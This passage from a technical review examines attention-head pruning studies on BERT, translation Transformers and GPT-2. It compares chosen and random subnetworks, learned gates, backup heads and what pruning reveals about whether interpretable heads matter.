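| QQP | 23 heads, 3 blocks | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 19 heads, 2 blocks | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| MRPC | 28 heads, 4 blocks | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| RTE | 11 heads, 2 blocks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| WNLI | none | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| QNLI | 31 heads, 5 blocks | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
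| CoLA | 34 heads, 9 blocks | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| STS-B | 24 heads, 1 block | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Three of the six ties, on MRPC, RTE and WNLI, mean very little. Even the super-survivors scored about the same on these tasks as a baseline that always gives the most common answer, so none of the subnetworks had learned much that could distinguish them. The other three ties, on MNLI, QQP and SST-2, are informative. On the remaining three tasks the choice of components mattered, in two cases enormously.

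CoLA is the task most directly about grammar, and the super-survivors scored 0.49 on it while the other subnetworks scored 0.15 or less. One would expect this result if judging grammar depended on particular components. It doesn't show that those components are heads, because the super-survivors on CoLA also included nine of the 12 feed-forward blocks.

Only three blocks were left over for CoLA, so a bad subnetwork would have had to reuse some of the good ones to reach nine. If it did, it lost most of its score despite the shared blocks, which would suggest that the heads were responsible. If it had only three blocks, the missing blocks could explain the low score. The paper does not specify which happened. Keeping the nine blocks fixed and changing only the heads would separate the two explanations.

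The comparison on STS-B is cleaner because three subnetworks of 24 heads and one block fit into BERT without overlapping. The super-survivors hold only about a tenth of the model's weights but scored 0.80, against 0.12 and 0.13 for the others, and none of these scores varied by more than 0.03 between runs, so it clearly mattered which components were present. The single block could still explain the difference, and the STS-B task is to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, so the result is not specifically evidence for syntactic heads.

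On QNLI, STS-B and CoLA, the weakest small subnetworks did about as well as the larger BERT with random weights. The bad subnetwork scored 0.57 on QNLI and 0.13 on STS-B, compared with 0.59 and 0.14 for random weights, and both were close to zero on CoLA. Pre-training seems to have given these components almost nothing useful for these three tasks. On MNLI, however, the bad subnetwork scored 0.77, well above the 0.63 for random weights, so many different parts of BERT held something useful for that task.

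The amount of training data may explain some of this pattern. MNLI and QQP have more than 350,000 examples each, enough for a subnetwork to learn much of the task during fine-tuning. CoLA and STS-B have fewer than 10,000, so a subnetwork has to rely more on what it already contains. The explanation does not fit every task, because QNLI has more examples than SST-2. Training on equal-sized samples from each task would test whether the amount of data matters.

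### Pruning single weights

Prasanna and colleagues repeated the main experiment with the subnetworks they had made by removing the smallest individual weights. Chen, Frankle and colleagues did something similar in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT, removed the smallest tenth of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their pre-trained values and repeated the cycle until they reached the smallest subnetwork that still matched the full model. That subnetwork had 50 percent of the weights removed for CoLA and 70 percent for MNLI.

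In both studies the choice of weights mattered a great deal.

| Task | Prasanna: good | Prasanna: random | Prasanna: bad | Chen: chosen | Chen: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| QNLI | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| SST-2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CoLA | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| STS-B | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

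The good subnetworks matched or nearly matched the full model, even though they were smaller than those made of whole heads and blocks. Chen and colleagues found that random pruning came close to their method, if at all, only when they removed 10 to 20 percent of the weights. They note that earlier work that pruned whole components of image networks had found little support for the lottery ticket hypothesis, and they regard the two BERT studies as complementary.

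BERT has bad weights but, on some tasks, no bad heads. One likely reason is that removing a head leaves the other heads intact, whereas removing half of the weights at random damages every head. A head that finds the object of a verb can still do so after its neighbours are removed, but it may not if it loses half its own weights.

When researchers prune by weight size, the bad subnetworks consist mostly of the weights closest to zero, so their components produce weak outputs and may be hard to train for that reason alone. On CoLA, about 64 percent of the weights in heads and blocks survived pruning, so at least 44 percent of the bad subnetwork's weights must also belong to the good subnetwork, yet the bad one scored only 0.02. Sharing many weights with a good subnetwork is therefore not enough for a good score if those weights are scattered across damaged components.

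On SST-2, every pre-trained subnetwork in the table scored at least 0.82, but on CoLA and STS-B the random ones lost most of the full model's performance, as the small random subnetworks of heads and blocks had. So whether random subnetworks do almost as well as good ones depends partly on the task and on how much of the model is left.

Chen and colleagues also tested what makes the pre-trained weights useful. They kept the same chosen positions but shuffled the pre-trained values within each layer, which preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. On MNLI the shuffled subnetwork scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for new random weights and 0.83 for the original values. On CoLA the corresponding scores were 0.04, 0.00 and 0.54. Suitable weight sizes help a little, but most of the benefit, and nearly all of it on CoLA, comes from how pre-training arranged the weights.

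In a further experiment, they chose which weights to keep using BERT's pre-training task of predicting hidden words. With 70 percent of the weights removed, this subnetwork did at least as well on every other task as the subnetwork chosen for that task. Most subnetworks chosen on GLUE tasks transferred less well. The weights that matter for BERT's original task seem to be a better guide to its general abilities than the weights that survive on any one GLUE task. This is relevant to the comparison with translation, where researchers pruned models on the task the models had learned from the start. But the result is about individual weights, and whole heads might behave differently.

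### What retraining can measure

Prasanna and colleagues described their results for heads and blocks as good news for making BERT smaller but bad news for interpreting it. They suggested that random subnetworks may do so well because most components are redundant and almost any selection contains the same information, though the importance scores may instead be too crude to tell useful components apart. They also questioned whether high GLUE scores reflect knowledge of language at all, since BERT is known to exploit accidental patterns in such datasets. If a few telltale words are enough to solve a task, a subnetwork can do well on it without any head that tracks grammar.

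The results from the bad subnetworks show that most of BERT's components are potentially useful for fine-tuning, but they do not prove that each component holds linguistic information. Pre-training may just have made the components easier to train. The shuffling experiment suggests that the sizes of the weights are not the main reason, though the arrangement of the weights could also make learning easier without representing anything about grammar.

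A more basic limit is that retraining measures what a set of components can learn, which may differ from what it did in the original model. On MNLI, the bad subnetworks scored 0.60 when cut out of the fine-tuned model and 0.80 after retraining. On CoLA, the super-survivors rose from 0.13 to 0.49. These subnetworks learned much of what they could finally do after the other components were removed.

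Two subnetworks can therefore reach the same score after retraining even if their heads had very different roles before. Suppose one head in the full model links verbs to their subjects, and the model depends on it. If another head can learn to do this in a few passes through the training data, a subnetwork without the original head may do just as well. Equal scores would show that the original head is replaceable, but not that the full model wasn't using it.

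The translation experiments have a milder form of the same problem. Their encoder also kept training during pruning, but it did not have to relearn the task, so the surviving heads had more opportunity to keep their existing roles.

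## Random pruning as a test of importance

Prasanna's group compared chosen components with random ones in BERT, but Voita's group made no such comparison for translation. If a translation model recovers just as well after losing random heads, surviving a pruning procedure is weak evidence of a head's importance. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (*On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, 2020) tested this on both BERT and translation models. They removed heads without scoring them, trained the remaining model, and measured how much performance recovered.

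### Removing heads at random

Their translation model had the same design and number of heads as Voita's, and they trained it on 2.5 million sentence pairs each for English–Russian and English–German. They then set randomly chosen heads to zero and trained the model for another 30 epochs. They fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs after pruning. For each setting, they averaged the results of three random selections.

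| Heads removed | English–Russian BLEU | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.09 | 27.95 |
| 25% | 29.59 | 28.19 |
| 50% | 29.38 | 28.02 |
| 60% | 28.94 | 27.88 |
| 75% | 28.22 | 27.49 |
| 87% | 27.47 | 26.92 |

Removing 60 percent of the heads lowered BLEU by at most 0.15, and removing 75 percent lowered it by less than one point. Removing 87 percent left each layer with one head for each kind of attention and lowered the English–Russian model's score by 1.62. Michel and colleagues had seen a drop of 13.56 BLEU after reducing a single layer of a larger model to one head without retraining the model.

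The losses from pruning may be larger than they look. The English–Russian model gained half a BLEU point after pruning removed a quarter of its heads. Having fewer heads might help a little, but 30 more epochs of training probably help too, and Budhraja and colleagues don't state whether the full model got the same extra training. The loss at 60 percent pruning would be 0.65 BLEU instead of 0.15 if it were measured from the best pruned model rather than the full one.

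Even so, the result limits how much the model can depend on any single head. When 60 percent of heads are pruned at random, each head is removed in about 60 percent of selections. If the model needed one verb → subject head and no other head could replace it, most selections would do visible damage. Yet the scores for different selections typically varied by only about 0.2 BLEU. BLEU could still miss damage to a rare construction, and heads with the same role could compensate for each other's removal.

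In BERT, removing half the heads lowered average accuracy on four GLUE tasks from 89.9 to 89.0 percent. The loss was smallest on QQP (0.3 points) and largest on QNLI (1.6 points). With 90 percent of the heads removed, leaving about 14, BERT still scored 87.4 percent on QQP but fell from 91.7 to 81.8 percent on QNLI. All the feed-forward blocks stayed in place, unlike in Prasanna's main experiment.

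### Removing the parts thought to matter most

Budhraja and colleagues also controlled how many heads each layer of the translation model kept. Based on Voita's results, they assumed the important heads were in the lower layers of self-attention and the higher layers of decoder-to-encoder attention. They tested two configurations at each pruning level. At 50 percent, the first kept six heads in each of these layers and two in each of the others, and the second reversed these numbers. They still chose the heads within each layer at random.

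| Heads removed | BLEU, more heads in important layers | BLEU, fewer heads in important layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Favouring the important layers helped slightly at three levels and hurt slightly more at the other two, so there is no sign that it matters. But the test was mild, because every important layer kept at least one head even in the second layout, and after retraining that head may have done most of what the layer had done before.

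A third set of layouts varied the kind of attention. Voita's gates had removed encoder heads first, which suggested they were the least important.

| Heads removed | BLEU, fewest encoder heads | BLEU, fewest decoder-to-encoder heads | BLEU, fewest decoder self-attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 28.96 | 29.00 | 29.13 |
| 60% | 28.48 | 28.78 | 28.48 |
| 75% | 27.95 | 27.96 | 28.04 |
| 82% | 27.24 | 26.95 | 27.83 |

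In the scores Budhraja and colleagues report, the layout with the fewest decoder self-attention heads came first three times out of four and the one with the fewest encoder heads never did, although they write that each of the three layouts came first at least once. Most of the margins are too small to trust, but at 82 percent pruning the gap is about 0.6 BLEU. If anything, decoder self-attention heads were the easiest to remove.

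For BERT, they removed all the heads from whole layers, leaving only those layers' feed-forward blocks. They found no consistent difference between removing heads from the top layers and from the bottom ones. Removing them from middle layers was worse than removing them from the same number of layers split between top and bottom in 14 of 16 comparisons, and on QNLI and SST-2 it lowered accuracy by about two more points on average. The next table gives the average accuracy on the four tasks for every way they removed half of BERT's heads.

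| Heads removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.9 |
| Random half | 89.0 |
| Odd-numbered layers | 88.7 |
| Top three and bottom three layers | 88.3 |
| Even-numbered layers | 87.3 |
| Top six layers | 87.2 |
| Bottom six layers | 87.0 |
| Middle six layers | 86.4 |

The middle layers may look important partly because they are next to each other. Removing the middle six leaves six layers in a row without attention, while removing the top three and bottom three leaves two separate runs of three. Removing the middle six gave a score less than a point lower than removing the top six or the bottom six, which are also consecutive. Budhraja and colleagues also recommend against pruning consecutive layers, but the low score after removing the even-numbered layers shows that spacing can't be the whole explanation.

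### What the experiments did not remove

Budhraja and colleagues conclude that interpreting heads "does not strongly inform pruning". They note that earlier studies had linked a head's importance to its layer, its kind of attention and its function, but they tested only the first two. They didn't label heads as positional or syntactic, or compare removing such heads with removing others. Their results therefore don't show that syntactic heads are as easy to remove as the rest.

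The choice of tasks also favors random pruning. The study left out CoLA, STS-B and three other small datasets because earlier studies had found their results noisy and unstable. That is sensible, but in Prasanna's smallest subnetworks, random components had failed on STS-B and on CoLA, the grammar task. They had nearly matched the chosen components on MNLI, QQP and SST-2, which are three of the four remaining tasks.

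### Random removal compared with learned gates

For the component experiment, Budhraja and colleagues copied the head counts that learned gates had produced in Voita's English–Russian WMT model, so the two studies can be roughly compared. The table shows the change in BLEU from each study's own full model, along with the results for the small models that Voita and colleagues trained from scratch. The last column comes from Budhraja's first experiment, which did not use the copied counts. In that column, the first and last rows are for about 72 and 27 heads.

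| Heads left | Learned gates | Trained from scratch | Random, copied counts | Random, no copied counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 | +0.29 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 | −0.15 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 | −0.87 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.85 | −1.12 |

When random pruning copies the head counts left by the learned gates, it lowers BLEU more than the gates do at every size. The gap grows from 0.15 BLEU with 75 heads remaining to 1.15 with 26. One would expect this if a model has many adequate sets of 75 heads but few of 26.

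The last column weakens that reading. Without the copied counts, random removal did at least as well as the gates with 58 or more heads left, and at the smallest size it trailed by about 0.4 BLEU instead of 1.15. The copied counts leave very few encoder heads, which may be enough when the gates have picked them and the encoder has adjusted to them, but not when they are picked at random.

The two groups also report the head counts differently. Voita's group list encoder heads, then decoder self-attention, then decoder-to-encoder attention, while Budhraja and colleagues reverse the last two. If both descriptions are right, the gates kept 12 decoder-to-encoder heads in the smallest model and random removal kept nine. The difference is never more than four heads, but it would slightly disadvantage random removal.

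Part of the remaining gap may also come from differences in training rather than in which heads were selected. The two groups trained their models separately, and their full models scored 29.6 and 29.09. The gates closed gradually while the encoder and decoder weights adjusted, whereas Budhraja's group removed all the chosen heads at once and then trained the model. Closing random heads one by one might have lowered the score less.

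Voita's experiment left open whether pruned models beat small new ones only because they inherit trained weights. Comparing randomly pruned models with models trained from scratch helps answer this, because the randomly pruned models also inherited trained weights. With 36 or fewer heads left, they did little or no better than the models trained from scratch, so inheritance alone probably does not explain the gates' advantage. With 58 heads, however, random removal without the copied counts beat training from scratch by half a point.

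Learned gates are also hard to train well. Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, ran Voita's published code on an English–German model of the same design. The model lost 0.3 BLEU after 22 percent of its heads were pruned, 2.0 after 53 percent and 4.3 after 67 percent. Changing the learning rate and its schedule did not help, and the models did not recover even when the pruning phase lasted as long as the original training. Budhraja's English–German model lost less than 0.5 BLEU when 75 percent of its heads were pruned at random. The advantage that the table shows for learned gates therefore depends on a training run that another group could not reproduce on a different language pair.

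### Pruning early by confidence

Behnke and Heafield wanted faster translation, and they tried removing heads before the model had finished learning. They used Voita's confidence measure, the average of a head's largest attention weight. For a Turkish–English model with 144 heads, the procedure was:

1. Train the model for 12,000 batches and save its weights.
2. Train it for another 8,000 batches and measure each head's confidence.
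3. Remove the eight least confident heads.
4. Reset the remaining weights to the saved values, and repeat from step 2.
5. When enough heads are gone, train the model to the end.

The resetting follows Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket research, except that the weights return to an early checkpoint instead of their initial values. With 72 percent of the heads removed, the average score on three test sets fell by 0.1 BLEU, from 22.6 to 22.5, and with 83 percent removed, it fell by 0.7.

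As pruning went on, the decoder's self-attention heads soon survived almost only in the first layer. When 72 percent of all heads had been pruned, that layer had six of its eight self-attention heads left, the second layer had one, and the other four had none. Decoder-to-encoder heads survived mainly in the higher layers, as they had under Voita's gates. In the encoder, the first and last layers generally kept more heads than the middle layers.

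The balance between kinds of attention was almost the reverse of what Voita's gates had left.

| Method | Encoder heads | Decoder self-attention heads | Decoder-to-encoder heads | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates, English–Russian | 5 | 9 | 12 | −0.7 |
| Confidence, Turkish–English | 16 | 4 | 4 | −0.7 |

The languages and models differ, so the selection rule may not be the only cause. But the table gives reason to doubt that the kind of head that survives is the kind that translation needs. A decoder-to-encoder head that usefully blends several source words would have low confidence, so this rule would remove it early.

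Behnke and Heafield ran two controls. In the first, they trained a large English–German model with fewer heads from the start. Using eight heads per layer instead of 16 did no harm, and using two lowered the score by 0.6 BLEU, so part of the reduction in heads needs no pruning. In the second, they took a small English–German model, pruned only its 48 encoder heads, and then retrained each pruned layout from new random weights. The retrained models scored 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU lower than the pruned ones. Since the layouts were identical, the pruned models' small advantage must come from their weights, which the researchers had saved after 25,000 batches of training.

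Neither control tests the confidence rule. Testing it would require removing random heads on the same schedule, which neither control did. The model does almost all its training after the heads are removed, so it might have adapted equally well to a random choice. One comparison suggests that at least the distribution of heads across layers matters little. Removing three encoder heads per round left 12 spread unevenly, with none in the second layer and four in the sixth. Removing six per round left two in each layer. The two models' scores differed by 0.4 BLEU or less, and which one scored higher depended on the hardware that ran them.

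They also did not label the surviving heads. Labels would have been hard to interpret anyway because, judging by Voita's confidence scores, this rule would tend to keep positional heads and remove the rare-word head whether or not the model needs them.

### Choosing between heads under equal conditions

A fair test of selection would remove the same number of heads from each layer, at the same point in training, and vary only the choice of heads. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Know What You Don't Need*, came close to this with BERT-base. They removed half the heads before fine-tuning, choosing them either at random or with a small image-recognition network that scores attention maps. They trained this network to choose heads whose removal would preserve the distances between BERT's sentence vectors. They also tried removing heads during or after fine-tuning, using learned gates and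 Michel's importance score.

| Method, with half the heads removed | Average of seven GLUE tasks | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 81.1 | 57.8 |
| Attention-map network, then fine-tuning | 81.1 | 57.3 |
| Importance score, then retraining | 80.5 | 53.2 |
| Random, then fine-tuning | 79.3 | 52.4 |
| Importance score, no retraining | 79.0 | 54.8 |
| Learned gates | 77.2 | 52.1 |

Random removal beat both learned gates and the importance score without retraining, but it scored nearly two points lower than the attention-map network. The choice of heads probably explains this gap, since the two methods removed the same number of heads from each layer and used the same fine-tuning settings. The gap was largest on CoLA, where random removal lost 5.5 points and the network lost 0.6, which supports the suspicion that leaving out CoLA made random pruning look safer than it is. The random figures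 are averages of five selections, some of which did well while others did much worse.

The network's scores also bear on interpretability. For one sentence, Zhang and colleagues show two high-scoring attention maps and two low-scoring ones. In one high-scoring map, tokens attend to earlier words, and the other links "address" to its distant object "issues". The low-scoring maps are nearly uniform or direct every token to the special opening token. Four maps are only an illustration, but counting how many interpretable maps the network kept and removed would directly test whether interpretable heads have an advantage.

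The choice of heads matters much more when the model isn't trained further after pruning. *Entropy Meets Importance* compares pruning by importance score with random removal in BERT models that had already been fine-tuned. With 10 percent of the heads removed, the importance score did better by less than one point on average. With half removed, it averaged 79.5, compared with 69.8 for random removal. Removing the heads with the most concentrated attention first was worse than random removal when 30 or 50 percent of heads were removed, which gives some support to Behnke and Heafield's decision to keep confident heads.

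Light pruning can hide such differences. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) found that random removal in GPT-2 sometimes did better than a score-based method when at most about 12 percent of the heads were removed. Models that write out their reasoning tolerate less pruning. Mishra pruned four of them without retraining, and even with the better of his two main rankings, each lost half its accuracy on maths problems once 12 to 15 percent of its heads were removed. In a preliminary check on one model with seven billion parameters, he also removed three random early heads, one at a time. Removing two of them made almost no difference, but removing the third lowered the score by 45 points. An average over a few random selections can therefore depend heavily on whether one of them includes such a head.

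A head's importance can also change as others are removed. Guo and Sheridan (*Greedy-Gnorm*, 2026) argue that a ranking made on the full model goes out of date during pruning, so they remove one head at a time and recalculate every score before choosing the next. Their score multiplies the sizes of the gradients for a head's query, key and value weights. With about 20 percent of its heads left, their BERT model had 90.1 percent accuracy, down from 96.8, and the method preserved accuracy better than random removal did.

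## How the remaining heads adapt

The drop in performance from removing a head depends on which other heads remain and whether they can change. Michel and colleagues measured this drop with the rest of the model fixed, while Voita and colleagues let the rest of the encoder train as the gates on the heads closed. Two studies could therefore disagree about whether syntactic heads matter even if their models worked the same way.

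### An example with three heads

Suppose a model has three heads. Heads A and B both link verbs to their subjects, and either can do this alone. Head C does something minor. Removing A or B alone does not change the loss, removing both raises it by 5, and removing C raises it by 0.3.

A test that removes one head at a time ranks C first, with A and B tied at zero, so the only head without a syntactic role appears to be the most important. Pruning the two lowest-ranked heads would remove A and B and do the greatest possible damage.

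Joint pruning compares whole sets of heads. If every open head adds a penalty $\lambda$ to the loss, as with learned gates, the totals are:

| Heads kept | Extra loss | Total, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0 | **0.2** | 2.0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.3 | 0.4 | **1.3** |
| C alone | 5 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
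| None | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Pruning removes C only under the high penalty, but it keeps exactly one of A and B under both penalties. A and B are equally good, so the random seed determines which one survives. Every run therefore preserves the syntactic role, but not always in the same head.

This could explain why BERT's surviving heads varied so much between runs. If three quarters of its heads came in such pairs and every run kept the same heads from the remaining quarter, kappa would be about 0.25, within the range Prasanna and colleagues found. But kappa would be the same if the heads in the first group did nothing useful and each run kept half of them by chance. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to label the surviving heads in each run and check whether the same roles were always present.

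The example also shows why survival rates can mislead. At the high penalty, one of the two syntactic heads survives and C does not, so syntactic heads look more likely to survive. At the low penalty, still only one syntactic head survives, but C does too, so syntactic heads look less likely to survive, even though their role is worth far more than C's at both penalties.

Gradient scores, like single removals, miss heads A and B when either one is enough on its own. While B is fully open, closing A slightly doesn't change the output, so A's gradient is zero, and the same is true of B. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They studied connections between components, not whole heads, and proved that the smallest set of connections that reproduces a model's output needs only one connection from each OR gate,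 and that it can be any of them. In their analysis, gradient-based rankings find none of an OR gate's connections, while learned masks and step-by-step removal find some.

Recalculating the scores after each removal, as Guo and Sheridan do, solves the problem in this example, because B's score rises to 5 once A is gone. Removing a tenth of the heads per round, as Prasanna and colleagues do, gives less protection, because one round could remove both A and B.

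### Backup heads in trained models

Some attention heads in real models act as backups for others. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had identified three main heads that help the model write the right name, and eight backups. Removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

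To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much a head's effect grows once a chosen set of heads $S$ is gone:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the model's output when head $u$ is removed from the intact model, $\delta z_{u \mid S}$ is the change when $u$ is removed after $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. In the three-head example, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 5 and leaves C's at 0.3, so B scores 5 and C scores 0.

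They tested how well different methods separate the eight backup heads from the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model reached 0.60, the best gradient-based method that used only the intact model reached 0.67, and their own method reached 0.94. Their method's result fell to 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups were specific to the three name-writing heads.

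They also proved that a completely inactive backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in every measurement made on one head at a time in the intact model. In that case, a more precise fixed-head score would not separate the two.

GPT-2's weights never changed in these experiments, so the compensation was immediate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) had also reported that after a whole layer of attention heads was removed, a later layer appeared to perform its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that Pythia-1B partly made up for the loss of many later-layer heads.

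*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensation for a removed component often comes from components that were already counteracting it, rather than from others taking over its job. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later component subtracts 2 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. Two thirds of the head's contribution seems to have been replaced, although no other component has taken over its job. Removing the later component as well would not lower the score any further, whereas it would if that component had replaced the head.

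Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They varied the signal from one or two key neurons and measured how much 81 later components, mostly parts smaller than a head, contributed to the answer. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those components worked against it. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also showed this roughly linear relationship, and all seven worked against the main heads.

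On this account, the backup heads were active all along, whereas Gong's proof concerns backups that do nothing until they are needed. Both accounts imply that the effect of removing one head can be smaller than what that head contributes.

### Joint selection without retraining

Joint pruning in translation models changed both which heads were present and what the remaining heads had learned. Nam and colleagues separated the two changes by training gates on all the heads of Llama 3 models while keeping the weights fixed. They called a head "facilitating" if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close it, and repeated the procedure with ten seeds. The table shows the range of results for four models, as a percentage of heads.

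| Task | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 68–73 |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7 | 57–75 |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74–81 |

On the syntax task, almost no head was facilitating in every run, but more than two thirds were in at least one. Retraining can't explain this variation, because the weights never changed. The seed alone can determine which of several adequate sets of heads survives.

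However, the heads were not completely interchangeable. About a quarter of them were facilitating in a typical syntax run. Over ten runs, about 30 percent of heads were never facilitating and about 1 percent always were. If the facilitating quarter had been random in each run, only about 5 percent of heads would never have been facilitating, and practically none would always have been.

A single run can therefore miss heads with a known function. In one of the models, Nam and colleagues transplanted heads' outputs between prompts to identify those that performed specific steps of a task, such as retrieving the right word. They then took each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 runs, because a head could look irrelevant in one run and facilitating in another. The heads with identified functions scored significantly higher than the rest. This suggests that they are more likely to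 belong to at least one adequate set of heads, though they may not survive a given run.

### Wen's explanation of the conflict

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, address the conflict between the pruning studies directly. They contrast Voita's result with Kovaleva's finding that, on most tasks, the head in each layer whose removal did the most damage did not tend to be interpretable. They conjecture that the results differ because the studies define importance differently:

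- If importance means the damage from disabling one head while the others stay fixed, studies will mostly find no strong link between importance and interpretability.
- If the other heads can adapt, as when training optimises all of them together under a penalty on their number, the remaining heads will tend to be interpretable.

Wen and colleagues consider the adaptive definition more practical. Transformers aren't usually trained to work with a head missing, and several heads may perform one operation together, so it makes sense to let the remaining heads adjust. But after a lot of adjustment, the surviving heads no longer correspond one to one with the original heads, so their roles and importance may reveal little about the original model. In the three-head example, pruning could remove both A and B, and C could then learn to do what they did, much as some heads in Voita's translation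 models took on new roles.

Prasanna's negative result fits the conjecture too, since their importance score treats the other heads as fixed within each round. But the opposing studies used different models, tasks and definitions of interpretability, and any of these could account for the disagreement. The conjecture also assumes that interpretable heads have more duplicates or backups than other heads do. If heads with no recognisable role had just as many, both kinds would look equally unimportant in fixed-head tests. Pruning the same model by both methods, with one set of labels for all its heads, would test the conjecture directly.

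### Solving a task without a recognisable pattern

Wen's paper is mainly about a further problem, that a head can do essential work without a recognisable attention pattern. The experiments used small Transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets, such as "[()]". To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know which opening bracket is still unmatched, so one would expect a head to attend to that bracket.

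Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer can generate balanced bracket sequences of any length with uniform attention. The head adds up vectors from the brackets. If the vectors for a matching pair cancel out, only the unmatched brackets affect the total, and the feed-forward block can use that total to predict what comes next. The attention map is the same whatever the brackets are, so it shows nothing about how the model solves the task.

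Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. All the models predicted the closing bracket with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most did not attend to the unmatched bracket in the expected way. Across 40 random initialisations, the average squared difference between two models' attention maps for the same sequence was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the models had information about position. For completely random maps it was 2.85.

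Conversely, some models that had learned to copy their input had heads that attended neatly to closing brackets, a pattern unrelated to copying. The residual connection could have carried the input forward without attention.

These models had only a few layers, and brackets are much simpler than language. Wen and colleagues also point out that recognisable patterns do appear in models trained on natural text. But their result means that a surviving head with no label may still help process structure, and that comparing labels before and after pruning can miss this.

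### Looking for replacements in the weights

If particular heads compensated for the pruned ones, their weights might change more than those of other remaining heads. To check this, Budhraja and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned BERT model on MNLI and measured the average change in the size of each remaining head's query, key and value weights.

In all the experiments that removed whole layers of heads, the average change differed by less than 10 percent between any two layers. The researchers also saw no pattern related to a head's position or its distance from the pruned heads. They concluded that the remaining heads compensated roughly equally, and that no particular heads had taken over.

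However, the size of the change in a head's weights is a poor guide to how much its role has changed. Suppose a head scores the previous word at 4.2 and the verb's subject at 4.0. Softmax over these two words gives them attention weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If training raises the subject's score to 4.4, the attention weights swap, and a positional head has started to behave like a syntactic one after a 10 percent change in one score. Large weight changes can also have no effect. Doubling all of a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves every attention weight unchanged.

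Averaging over a layer also hides changes in individual heads. If one of a layer's 12 heads changed twice as much as the others, the layer's average would rise by only 8 percent. The researchers plotted each head separately, but they report no comparable figures for single heads. They also don't report the same measurement for an unpruned model, although fine-tuning changes BERT's weights whether or not heads are missing. The measurement leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights in BERT's layers and could have partly compensated for the missing heads.

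The limits of this approach are clearest in GPT-2's backup heads, which became much more important after the main heads were removed, even though their weights did not change.

The results suggest that fine-tuning on MNLI did not concentrate its changes in a few heads. But random sets of components did nearly as well as chosen ones on this task, so the pruned heads may have done little specialised work that the remaining heads needed to replace.

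### A model that needs about one head per feature

If pruning preserves roles rather than individual heads, the number of surviving heads should depend on how many different roles a task involves. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically.

Each input is a sequence of tokens, all of them random noise except one, and the model has to find that token and output it. The relevant token contains a signal built from $F$ hidden features, which are fixed directions in the space of token vectors. The model is a single attention layer with $H$ heads:

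$$\hat{y}(X) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}(X k_h)^\top X$$

The rows of $X$ are the tokens, and $k_h$ is a learned vector that determines which tokens head $h$ attends to. The model averages the heads' outputs with equal weight. It has no feed-forward blocks or residual connections, and each head passes on the tokens without transforming them. The mathematical results apply when the token vectors are very long.

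Training happens in stages. If the signal has a consistent average direction, all the heads learn that direction first. They then separate and learn the remaining features, starting with those that vary most. When there are more heads than features, some heads end up redundant.

Sagitova and colleagues pruned trained models with eight heads ($H$) and four features ($F$). They removed heads greedily and rescaled the output to make up for the missing ones, without retraining. In five runs with different starting weights, they could remove about $H - F$ heads, or four, without much loss of performance, so the model needed roughly one head per feature.

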